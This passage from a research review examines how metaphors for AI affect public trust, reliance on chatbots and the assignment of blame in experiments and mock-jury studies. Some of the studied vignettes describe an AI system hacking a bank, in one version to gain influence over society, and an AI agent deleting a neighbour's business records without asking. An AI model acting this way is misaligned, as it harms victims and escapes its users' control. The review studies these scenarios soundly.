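| Race | AI as a contest to win | Almost none | About 6% |

Stone concludes that politicians speak "a language the public does not use". The figures differ greatly, but the two groups had different tasks. A person explaining AI to a friend has to say what it is, and "a kind of brain" is a natural start. A minister speaking in Parliament is usually discussing what the country should do next, and people often describe plans as journeys. The same minister might also say "brain" when explaining AI to a friend. Researchers would have to give both groups the same task to show a real gap. The elite sample also mixes parliamentary debates with statements by company executives, campaigners and academics, and the race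 metaphor was most common among people from industry. Diffusion calls the comparison "directional" because the sample is small.

The claim about power is weaker still. Diffusion notes that no elite metaphor used the power frame and infers that the public sees AI "as a question of power first". But the public's 7.5% in that frame includes people who compared AI to a digital assistant or a junior helper, and they were describing a useful subordinate rather than worrying about who controls the country. Other categories are just as broad. "Fed" with data counts as an animal metaphor, though people also talk about feeding paper into a printer.

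The British and American percentages aren't comparable, because Stone could assign several frames to one answer, while Cheng and colleagues put each answer in at most one cluster. But both publics often describe AI as a brain or a machine. Some of the British respondents in the "inauthentic" frame were thinking of "fake news and doctored pictures", which people make with AI, so their worry is closer to misuse than to the chatbot's indifference to truth that "bullshitter" describes. The "inauthentic" frame was much more common among people over 55 (14.9%) than among those aged 18 to 24 (4.1%).

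Stone calls "machine" the most politically useful frame because people can redesign a machine or switch it off but "cannot regulate a brain". The survey's own results don't really support this. The machine frame was most common among Market Optimists, who see little threat in AI and are outside what Stone describes as the coalition for regulation. It was also the leading frame among Pragmatic Sceptics, who are part of that coalition. The Alarmed Populists, the group most worried about AI, used mythical metaphors far more than average, and nearly all of them wanted stronger laws.

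### Concern and support for regulation in 2026

American opinion has become more negative since Cheng's survey ended. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of adults thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 and close to the 40% recorded in 2023. This share rose most among people under 30, from 36% to 47%. Only 27% of adults trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and 79% expected it to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years.

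Other polls show more positive views of AI, partly because their questions were different. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, surveyed 2,036 Americans early in 2026. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, 40% were excited about AI, 23% were concerned and 35% were both. In the British survey, 69% were more concerned than excited and 19% were more excited than concerned. But respondents to that survey couldn't answer "both", so those with mixed feelings had to choose a side or say they were unsure.

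Support for regulation is high in both Britain and the United States, but it is harder to show that it has grown. The best evidence of growth is a British survey series by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, cited by Diffusion, in which support rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024/25. In the United States, a 2025 Gallup survey cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) found that 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. The two questions differ too much for the six-point difference to show a rise. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on an October poll in which about eight in ten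 considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

The wording of the questions makes some of this support look firmer than it is. Diffusion found 85% support for stronger laws when the alternative was trusting companies to "innovate responsibly", which leaves out anyone who distrusts companies but doubts that new laws would work. In Fathom's survey, support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to give up some control.

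In its September survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents doing it. Even after a summer of news about agents breaking into other organisations' computers, 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. The survey had no question about metaphors, so this result doesn't show that most Americans think of AI as a tool. People may simply have had more experience of fraud than of rogue software. Yet 73% were also at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

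### Warm metaphors and growing worry

Much of the apparent conflict between the polls and Cheng's finding that metaphors were becoming warmer comes from their dates. Cheng and colleagues collected their answers in 2023 and 2024, and Gallup describes the two years before 2026 as a time of improving attitudes. Metaphors may have become warmer as opinions improved. The metaphor survey ended well before opinion turned, so it can't show whether people kept choosing warmer metaphors afterwards.

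The trends in Cheng's and Gallup's surveys could both be real, because the surveys asked about different things. Cheng asked how AI works, and many people answered by describing a chatbot they used. Gallup asked about society, employers and jobs. An office worker can call a chatbot a helpful assistant and still fear that her employer will replace her with it, and she has more reason to worry if the chatbot is good at her work. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that Americans were using chatbots more than ever, while more of them expected AI to affect them badly than well.

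Liking AI doesn't seem to reduce demand for regulation much. In the British survey, 30% of people from ethnic minorities and 17% of White British people were excited about AI, while 79% and 86%, respectively, wanted strong regulation. These groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a metaphor that made people feel a little warmer towards AI might hardly change which laws they want.

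## Experiments on trust, reliance and belief in machine minds

Several experiments have tested whether a metaphor changes how people think about a chatbot or use it, which the surveys couldn't show. Some ask what people believe about a model, such as whether it can reason or feel. Others measure trust, which is an attitude, or reliance, which is behaviour, such as changing an answer because a chatbot disagreed. A description might change trust without changing reliance, or the reverse. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, notes that research on people and machines has long distinguished between the two.

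### Toddlers, executives and fictional products

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to plan a holiday with a supposed travel bot. They told some participants that the bot was modelled after a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, and others that it was modelled after a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. A control group got no metaphor. In place of a real bot, customer-service workers typed the replies without knowing which description each participant had read.

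Participants expected the bot to be harder to use when it was described as a toddler or a teenager. After the conversation, though, they were more willing to keep using it under those descriptions, at 4.25 on a five-point scale, than when it was described as an executive or a professional, at 3.42. They seem to have judged the bot against their expectations, and so to have been more impressed that a "toddler" could book a flight to Berlin than that a "professional" could.

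The first experiment had 140 participants, but it comes close to a pure test of framing because only one phrase differed between the groups. In a later experiment, Khadpe and colleagues found that people were more interested in trying a system when its metaphor suggested competence. A company therefore has a reason to advertise its system as an expert even if customers end up less satisfied. The two results show that a metaphor can have opposite effects before and after people use a product.

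Before Nanna Inie and Emily Bender proposed substitutes for human-like wording, they tested whether such wording makes people trust a product. In Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, 954 people compared eight pairs of fictional products, such as two legal advisers or two shopping assistants. One description in each pair used human-like language and the other avoided it. When asked which product they would trust for their own use, participants chose the one described in human-like language 51% of the time, which is not reliably different from half.

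Preferences varied by product. People tended to prefer human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, but in the first of the two studies they preferred plain descriptions of drones. Inie and colleagues then swapped the types of human-like wording between products, and people again preferred human-like descriptions of the assistants. The product's purpose seems to have mattered more than which verbs described it.

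Participants had to choose one product from each pair, and some said they had picked the lesser of two evils, so a choice didn't always indicate trust. Even so, the result counts against the simple claim that human-like advertising makes people trust AI more. The experiment didn't test Bender and Inie's other reasons for their advice, such as making clear which people are responsible for a system.

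### Machine, tool or companion

Allison Chen of Princeton University and colleagues ran the most direct test of the metaphors discussed here, in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults, none with more than basic knowledge of AI, to watch one of three videos or no video. The videos were each under five minutes long, with the same narrator and a similar explanation of how language models learn from text. The machine video then explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips on writing requests. The companion video presented the models as social partners.

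Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from doing computations to feeling tired, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). They also rated how human-like the models are.

| What participants rated | After the companion video | Average of the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as feeling happy | 2.15 | 1.62 |
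| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

These effects are real but modest. The companion group still rated a model's emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale, even though the narrator had just told them that talking to one is like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". The effect remained when Chen's team left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn further conclusions of their own from the comparison. The machine and tool videos did not reliably change beliefs about mental capacities, perhaps because most people already thought of the models in roughly those terms.

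On a seven-point scale, people who watched the tool video trusted language models' output more (4.77) than people who watched the companion video (4.31). The other two groups fell in between, so it isn't clear whether the tool video raised trust, the companion video lowered it, or both. As would be expected from a video that taught people how to use the models, viewers of the tool video were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39) than people who saw no video (4.70).

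This last result suggests a problem with calling any of these results a framing effect, because a framing effect requires the facts described to stay the same. The researchers tried to keep the videos alike, but the scripts differ in content as well as metaphor. One explains probability, another teaches people to reword a vague request, and the third claims that models develop empathy and calls them "social and intelligent beings". The experiment shows that a five-minute message can change what people believe about language models, but not that the word "companion" in a headline would do the same.

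### Following Theta's answers

In August 2025 the team showed the same videos to 604 new participants and added a task. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response to each from a fictional language model called Theta. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, including some that reached the right answer. One response about Port Royal began with "yes", then stated that the Jamaican government had completely banned diving there, and then mentioned licensed diving tours.

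The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models, with no sign that the effect had changed in nine months. Across all groups, ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 on the items that both studies used, even though the models had improved in the meantime. The researchers suggest this was because people had become more familiar with the technology. The participants may also have differed, because the first study screened people by their knowledge of AI and the second by how often they used it.

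The videos had almost no effect on overall reliance, measured as how often a participant's final answer matched Theta's. Reliance ranged from 74% after the tool video to 77% after the companion video, a difference that could easily be chance. But viewers of the machine video followed only 57% of the responses in which Theta contradicted itself, compared with 62% across all participants. They followed 87% of the consistent responses, compared with 85% overall. The machine video's explanation of next-word prediction may therefore have made people read more carefully without reducing their trust in the model in general.

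Careful reading did not help much with these questions. Because half of the self-contradictory responses were still correct, participants across all groups got about 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta contradicted itself. When Theta was wrong, they got only 25% right. Outside an experiment, a self-contradictory answer is probably a better warning sign. But a false answer that is fluent and consistent has no such sign, and a video about how models work doesn't provide the facts needed to spot the error, such as whether diving is legal in Jamaica.

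As with the travel bot, using Theta also weakened the effect of the companion message. Companion viewers who did the task first rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, while those who rated the models before the task gave them 5.83. Ratings in the tool group were similarly lower after the task.

### Friends, teachers and trust

People who call AI a friend or a teacher may well trust it more than others do, even though the companion video didn't increase trust. In Myra Cheng's metaphor survey, people who compared AI to a god or a brain reported slightly more trust than otherwise similar people, which is compatible with the experiments.

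People who call a chatbot a friend may have trusted it before they used the metaphor. Suppose a chatbot has helped 30 out of 100 users through a difficult month, and those 30 now trust it and call it a friend. Telling the other 70 that it is a friend won't give them the same experience.

"Friend" and "teacher" also suggest different qualities, which may affect trust in opposite directions. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans to compare the populations of pairs of countries. After each answer, participants saw advice they believed came from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so it was about as accurate as they were. Participants switched 58% of the time when the advice conflicted with their answer. Those who considered ChatGPT more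 intelligent took its advice more often, while those who considered it more capable of feeling took it slightly less often.

The companion video raised both kinds of rating, so its effects on reliance could have cancelled out. A teacher's knowledge helps someone who wants to know the population of Colombia, but affection does not. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that feelings may matter more when the advice is about a relationship or mental health.

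In the same study, people who thought ChatGPT might be conscious were more likely to say that they trusted its advice in general, but no more likely to take it. Most surveys record only what people say, so a survey could find that belief in machine minds is correlated with trust while an experiment finds that it isn't correlated with reliance, and both could be right. This study was also correlational. It measured beliefs about ChatGPT without trying to change them, so it can't show that seeing a model as intelligent causes people to follow its advice.

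In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) say that people treat a model as an oracle when they ask it for a judgement or decision on a personal matter, such as "Is this relationship right for me?" Asking for a good place to start doesn't count, because it leaves the decision with the user. Oracle-style requests were more common among people with warmer perceptions of AI and among people who had been talking to sycophantic models, which agree with their users too readily. If the model's behaviour is part of the cause, changing how companies describe their chatbots would solve only part of the problem.

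Self-reports were unreliable here too. Cheng and colleagues analysed 140,000 messages donated by 52 people and found that they had underestimated how often they used a chatbot in this way. The study didn't test whether calling a model an oracle makes people defer to it.

### Warning labels

Warning labels, usually "AI can make mistakes", express much the same point as the bullshitter metaphor, but literally. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this label with more detailed warnings in an experiment on health information with 500 Americans. Everyone looked at the same five chatbot conversations with the short label underneath. Four of the five groups had first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer. In one example, a user mentions planning a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

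The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones. Adding an explanation of why models make these errors had no statistically significant further effect. Chen's machine video, which explained how models work, also didn't reliably change trust. Examples of a model's failures seem to affect people's trust more than explanations of how it works.

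Lower trust doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because people may also start to ignore good advice. The cards didn't make participants more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone followed bad advice. Participants who read the cards had also just rated the importance of each risk, so some may have guessed which answers the researchers expected.

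After reading the cards, people were less inclined to prefer a chatbot to an ordinary web search for medical questions, but they still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship. A warning about false answers gives a lonely person little reason to stop talking to a chatbot, so rules on companion chatbots would need to address dependence directly.

Since every group saw the short label, the experiment can't show whether the label works at all. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) compared no disclaimer with small, bold and banner disclaimers and found no significant difference in how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. But the study had only 52 participants, and its main question worked badly, since participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as the 3.40 for a bold one. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that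 the AI was honest about its limits. Companies should consider that users may read disclaimers this way, but the evidence is far too weak to support the subtitle's claim that disclaimers "create overconfidence".

The content of an answer probably affects reliance more than any label or metaphor. In Chen's second study, the choice of video changed overall reliance by about two percentage points, while a contradiction inside the answer changed it by 23. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites experiments in which expressions of uncertainty changed how much people relied on a model. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, although citations can also increase trust even when the sources don't support the claim. A regulator worried about misplaced reliance might therefore do more by requiring checkable sources than by regulating the wording of advertisements.

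### A few minutes online

Chen's participants rated the models within minutes of watching a video, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. The second study repeated the effect nine months later, but with new people. To measure how long it lasts, researchers would have to question the same people again after some weeks and allow for competing messages, since someone may see an advertisement for an AI companion and a report about a rogue agent on the same day.

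The samples in Chen's studies were also unusual. Participants came from Prolific, about two-thirds were women, and most had a university degree. The second study excluded anyone who used language models more than twice a week. This made sense for testing how a message affects people without firm opinions, but frequent users have their own experience to draw on and may be harder to influence.

Chen's team did not ask participants about policy, and it is hard to guess from the results how they would have answered. The companion video strengthened viewers' belief that the models have mental capacities but did not make viewers more trusting, so it could have led some to want stricter limits on the models and others to think the models deserve some protection.

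## Experiments on blame and liability

One objection raised in Scientific American to the word "hallucination" was that it may shift blame from people to the program. Freire and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a company escapes blame by pointing to its AI "agent", but they add that researchers still need controlled studies of such wording. To test whether wording shifts blame, an experiment must describe the same event in two ways. Most experiments on AI and blame compare two different events, such as a crime that a person ordered and a crime that the AI chose. If people blame the AI more for the crime it chose, they may be responding to the facts, whatever metaphor they have in mind.

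### Changing only the words

Wording can affect how much people blame a person. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) recounts an experiment about a Mrs Smith who reaches for a napkin. Some participants read that she "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", and others read that the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. Those who read that she toppled the candle blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Another team has since replicated the result.

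Petersen and Almor then ran a similar experiment with an AI. They had 122 students read about a chatbot called Dr. A.I. that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several patients ended up in hospital, one died, and the families prepared to sue the company. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on what it "knew", and "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the company had designed Dr. A.I. to give good advice, and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students rated each party's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 100.

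| Party | Average rating, agent version | Average rating, instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Petersen and Almor conclude that the agent wording makes people hold the company less responsible. But the averages barely differ, and people held the company slightly more responsible with the agent wording.

Petersen and Almor had good reason not to rely on averages, since many students answered exactly 0, 50 or 100. They used ordinal models, which take account of the order of the ratings but not the distances between them. They also let the effect of the wording vary with how much experience of AI a student reported (an interaction). For the AI's responsibility, this interaction was statistically significant. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when they read the agent version, while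 more experienced students did not. For the company's responsibility, both the wording and the interaction were significant. Petersen and Almor infer that all the students held the company less responsible in the agent version, and that the effect was stronger among the more experienced.

That conclusion is hard to draw from their model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent wording changes the company's score by −10 + 5*x*, where *x* is the logarithm of a student's experience. The wording then lowers the score by 10 points for a student with *x* = 0, leaves it unchanged for one with *x* = 2, and raises it by 10 points for one with *x* = 4. Statistical software would list −10 as the effect of the wording, but that number applies only to students with *x* = 0, and the average effect could be zero.

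In the company model, the wording term is negative and the interaction is positive, as in this example, so the effect of wording must weaken as experience increases and may reverse. It can't grow with experience and also have the same direction for everyone.

The direction of the effect is also doubtful, because it depends on which version Petersen and Almor coded as 1. Their description of the AI ratings matches the signs in that model only if they coded the instrument version as 1. If they used the same coding for the company ratings, then inexperienced students held the company more responsible in the agent version, and this difference shrank or reversed among experienced students. That result would fit the raw averages better than the published conclusion does.

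There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. Half the students rated their experience of AI at 10 or less out of 100, so "more experienced" often meant only slightly experienced. Only the agent version includes the statement that Dr. A.I. "made an error", which adds a judgement about fault as well as changing the grammar. Experience also mattered more than wording. The least experienced quarter of the students gave the AI an average of 59.6, compared with 33.8 from the most experienced quarter.

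An earlier experiment found a clearer effect, though it differed somewhat from the one critics of human-like language predict. In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait made with a machine-learning program for $432,500, and the publicity presented the program as its creator. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) told participants about a similar artwork and described the program either as a tool that an artist used or as an AI artist. In some versions the work sold at auction, and in others it violated copyright and led to a fine.

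Participants who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the program and to the technologist who had developed it, and less to the human artist. When they divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved, they also assigned more to the technologist and less to the artist. The agent description therefore moved part of the responsibility from the program's user to its developer, which shows that calling a system an "agent" can increase the blame placed on the company that built it. The result may not carry over to a medical chatbot, because describing a program as an artist is a much stronger change than using a different verb, and a copyright fine is less serious than a death.

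The effect of human-like wording may also depend on whether a report mentions the people behind the system. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants judged an AI system that decided which patients should get priority. About 37% mentioned the system's developer or user when explaining how much they blamed the system, and the rest blamed it significantly more than they did. This is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since someone who already blames the system has less reason to mention its developer or user. Both of Petersen and Almor's versions named the company and ended with a lawsuit against it, which may be why participants assigned the company the most responsibility under either wording.

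### Changing who chose the crime

Blame depends far more on what an AI system did than on the verbs used to describe it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 British and American participants to judge a fictional case in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after an interaction with a user called Henry Brown. Each participant read one of three versions and rated Brown's blame and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100, so the two ratings don't have to add up to 100.

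| What happened | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal of getting money and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The case is one of misuse when Brown orders the crime, and one of misalignment when the AI chooses it. Brown's blame was 37 points lower in the misalignment version, and the AI's was 26 points higher. In Petersen and Almor's experiment, the wording moved no average by more than 3 points on a similar scale. People seem to treat the same system more like a tool or more like an agent depending on who made the decision.

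The ratings don't strictly fit either metaphor. People wouldn't blame a crowbar for a burglary, but participants gave the AI 47 points of blame. When the AI chose the goal as well, Brown still got 49 points, although he had only told it about his political plans and his hope of raising money for a campaign. Asking participants to rate both parties may have encouraged them to give each some blame.

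Ratings of blame did not differ significantly when the AI chose the goal as well as the means. In that version, the AI infers that money would increase its influence over society and targets the bank for that reason. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI would find this much more alarming than a system that carries out a vague request badly, so ratings of blame are a poor guide to how dangerous a system is.

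The three texts also differ in tone. The text in which the AI chooses to hack after Brown's vague request says that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", while the text in which Brown orders the crime calls him "malicious". A cleaner experiment would describe each event in both tool-like and agent-like terms, so researchers could compare the effect of the words with the effect of the facts.

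Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found a similar shift in a story about a legal decision. Their 300 participants learned that a recommendation had given too little weight to mitigating information. In the first version, the AI had only searched for and organised documents. In the second, it had drafted a recommendation that a human reviewer could revise. In the third, it had done most of the analysis while the reviewer checked for obvious procedural errors. As the AI did more, the reviewer's perceived responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. The reviewer's authority and opportunities to intervene also changed between versions, so the study can't show which change mattered most.

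### The same act by a person, and the developer's share

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the bank. Together, these results and the earlier ones show how much blame a human and an AI each received for the same act.

| Act | Blame if Brown did it | Blame if the AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 86.7 | 57.3 |
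| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 87.1 | 47.4 |
| Told the other only to make money quickly | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose to hack the bank after that vague instruction | 93.9 | 73.7 |

The AI received 20 to 40 points less blame than a person did for the same act. The gap was largest when the act was ordered, probably because people assume that a person could have refused. The participants in the role-swap experiment were recruited separately and were older on average, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. Still, people who blame an AI don't seem to blame it as they would an employee who did the same thing.

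Carro and Lagnado next added the developer to the story. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer knew from its own tests that the system could plan attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had failed to test the system's security adequately. The developer's blame was high in both versions, at 77.8 in the first and 82.2 in the second.

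Adding a developer mainly reduced the blame given to the user, Brown. In the version where the AI chose to hack, his blame was 36.4, compared with 49.7 in the earlier experiment without a developer. It was lower even though in the new text he left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The AI's blame didn't fall significantly. Carro and Lagnado regard this as evidence against a "responsibility gap", the idea that nobody may be held responsible for what autonomous systems do. The result is good evidence that people will blame a developer they know to have been careless. But participants read that the developer had been careless, whereas a real victim would have to prove it, and the experiment didn't include a careful developer.

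In their last experiment, they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. In the misalignment case, Brown's blame was only 28.2. Because the crime was the same, this result comes closer than the others to showing the effect of description alone. Such a description might help a lawyer defending a user. But the new text also left out the paragraph about Brown's political campaign, which may account for some of the drop.

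Surveys about everyday chatbots also find people willing to blame companies. YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information. Most (54%) chose the company using the chatbot, while 26% chose its developer and 3% customers.

Using AI does not reliably excuse the user either. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* describes an experiment repeated in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants judged a person who had produced something harmful with a standard language model, with one trained further on the person's own writing, or without AI. The type of model did not significantly affect how much participants blamed the user, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more when they had used either type of model than when they had used none.

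### The moral crumple zone

Some researchers have the opposite worry, that a person will be blamed for a failure that the machine and its makers mostly caused. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator, who had only limited control, protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

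One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank. Other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. Two weeks later the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the story left out the designers of the control room and the managers, who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

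*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) extends the concern to medicine, where a doctor who uses an AI system to help make decisions could become a "liability sink", held legally liable for the system's errors. Such doctors are easy to blame because they are supposed to be the last check before harm occurs, and their failure to step in is more visible than a flaw in the system's design.

Liu and Li's participants, by contrast, assigned the legal reviewer less responsibility as the reviewer's control shrank. The difference may be that Liu and Li told participants exactly how little the reviewer could do, while an Associated Press report on Three Mile Island blamed the operators in its first paragraph and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. If so, a clear account of who controlled what would protect operators better than avoiding the word "agent".

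### Mock jurors and blame leakage

A jury can't order an AI system to pay, so jurors who blame the system have to assign that blame to another party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how jurors reassign it. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree as mock jurors and taught them that a party is legally at fault only if it acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and such harm was foreseeable.

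Each mock juror judged two of four cases, all involving a loss of $100,000. In one, an author emails an unpublished novel to a friend, who uploads it to a chatbot for comments. The company trains its system on the novel, strangers extract long passages from it, and the author loses a book deal. In another, a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to speed up a slow website, and the agent deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share. The other cases involve a voice-cloning scam and a dangerous weight-loss plan.

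The mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that the system was not a legal person and could not be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants in the main analysis, 69 (36%) assigned some of the fault to the AI system in at least one case. They blamed it far more often in the cases of the novel and the deleted records, where it had clearly contributed to the harm, than in the other two. Some treated the system as independent. One assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting the records "without checking with anyone first" and none to the company. Another assigned it 20% for leaking the novel, but thought it was "up to the deployer to teach it".

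These mock jurors did not need to see AI as human-like to blame it. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants how much the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves, and how much those systems can feel pain and pleasure. The correlations with blame were only 0.12 and 0.11, and neither was clearly different from zero. Epstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants who saw the art program as more human-like gave it more responsibility. The results may differ because Epstein's team asked about the program in the story, while Nguyen's asked about the systems participants use every day. A person may think ChatGPT feels nothing and still blame a fictional agent for deleting files.

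Once the AI system could no longer be at fault, part of its blame often moved to the victim or the user, which Nguyen and colleagues call blame leakage. The measured frequency of leakage depends on where the blame is assumed to belong. Under the absolute measure, the deployer should take over the AI's whole share, and any of it that goes to the victim or user is leakage. Under the proportional measure, the AI's share is removed and all the others are scaled up by the same factor. If the AI had *a*% of the fault, each remaining share is multiplied by 100/(100 − *a*), and only an increase beyond that for the victim or user counts as leakage.

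Three mock jurors who started with the same division of fault for the leaked novel show the difference.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| One juror, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | None |
| Another juror, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | Absolute only |
| The remaining juror, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | Absolute and proportional |

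On the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 (73%) of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault. It leaked to the victim alone in 23, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. On the proportional measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgements (27%).

The 73% figure includes people who only scaled up their earlier answers, so it overstates how many turned against victims. Even the 27% may be somewhat too high, because some participants may have changed their minds about the case for reasons other than learning that the AI could not be at fault. Every participant learned this, so there was no comparison group that simply answered the question twice.

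### What leakage costs the victim

A small shift in blame can cost a victim a lot of money. In an invented case, a company deploys an AI agent that deletes a shopkeeper's records, causing a $100,000 loss. The jurors think the shopkeeper, who kept no backups, is 40% at fault, the company 40%, and the agent 20%. They then learn that they can't assign fault to the agent.

The result depends on the rule the court applies. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Some American states add a 50% bar, so a victim who is at least half at fault gets nothing.

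| Where the agent's 20% goes | Victim's share of fault | Compensation under comparative negligence | Compensation with a 50% bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the deployer | 40% | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Half to the deployer, half to the victim | 50% | $50,000 | $0 |
| All to the victim | 60% | $40,000 | $0 |

Splitting the agent's share equally between the shopkeeper and the company costs the shopkeeper $10,000 under comparative negligence and $60,000 under the 50% bar. Proportional scaling gives the same split here because the two started with equal shares. The proportional measure therefore shows no leaked blame, even though the shopkeeper may recover nothing. The absolute measure is more useful for working out what victims lose, but it exaggerates how many people shift blame on purpose.

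The shopkeeper can also lose money if the agent's 20% share goes to a user who can't pay. The shopkeeper is still entitled to $60,000, but under proportionate liability each defendant pays only for its own share, so the shopkeeper collects $40,000 from the company and nothing from the user. Under joint and several liability, the shopkeeper could collect the full $60,000 from the company.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. They acknowledge that this would not help victims when the blame shifts only to them, as it did in about a quarter of the judgements that had blamed the AI.

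A more direct solution would be to tell jurors to count whatever the system did as the deployer's conduct. Courts already treat employers similarly. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the employee's share to the employer's. Comparing an AI agent to an employee could therefore help the victim, while presenting it as an independent culprit could help the company. Where strict product liability applies, comparing the system to a product can also shift its share of the fault to the deployer.

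Victims probably can't count on jurors to notice the problem and correct it. In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues explained the compensation rules and showed what each party would owe as participants entered their percentages. Among participants who had learned about a rule with a sharp cut-off, only 10 of 258 judgements crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned only about gradual rules. One mock juror reduced a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the cut-off, and repeated their earlier explanation almost word for word. Others who crossed a cut-off made new arguments about the facts and did not mention the money.

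Real jurors would also hear from lawyers and argue with one another, and the verdict form would probably have no line for the AI system. Inviting participants to blame the system and then removing that option may have created some of the leakage. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't vary how they described the AI, so their experiment can't show that a metaphor causes blame to leak. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of mock jurors the same evidence about the deleted records, having an expert witness call the system a tool in one group and an agent in the other, and comparing how much compensation each group awards the victim.

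## Experiments on which policies and risks people put first

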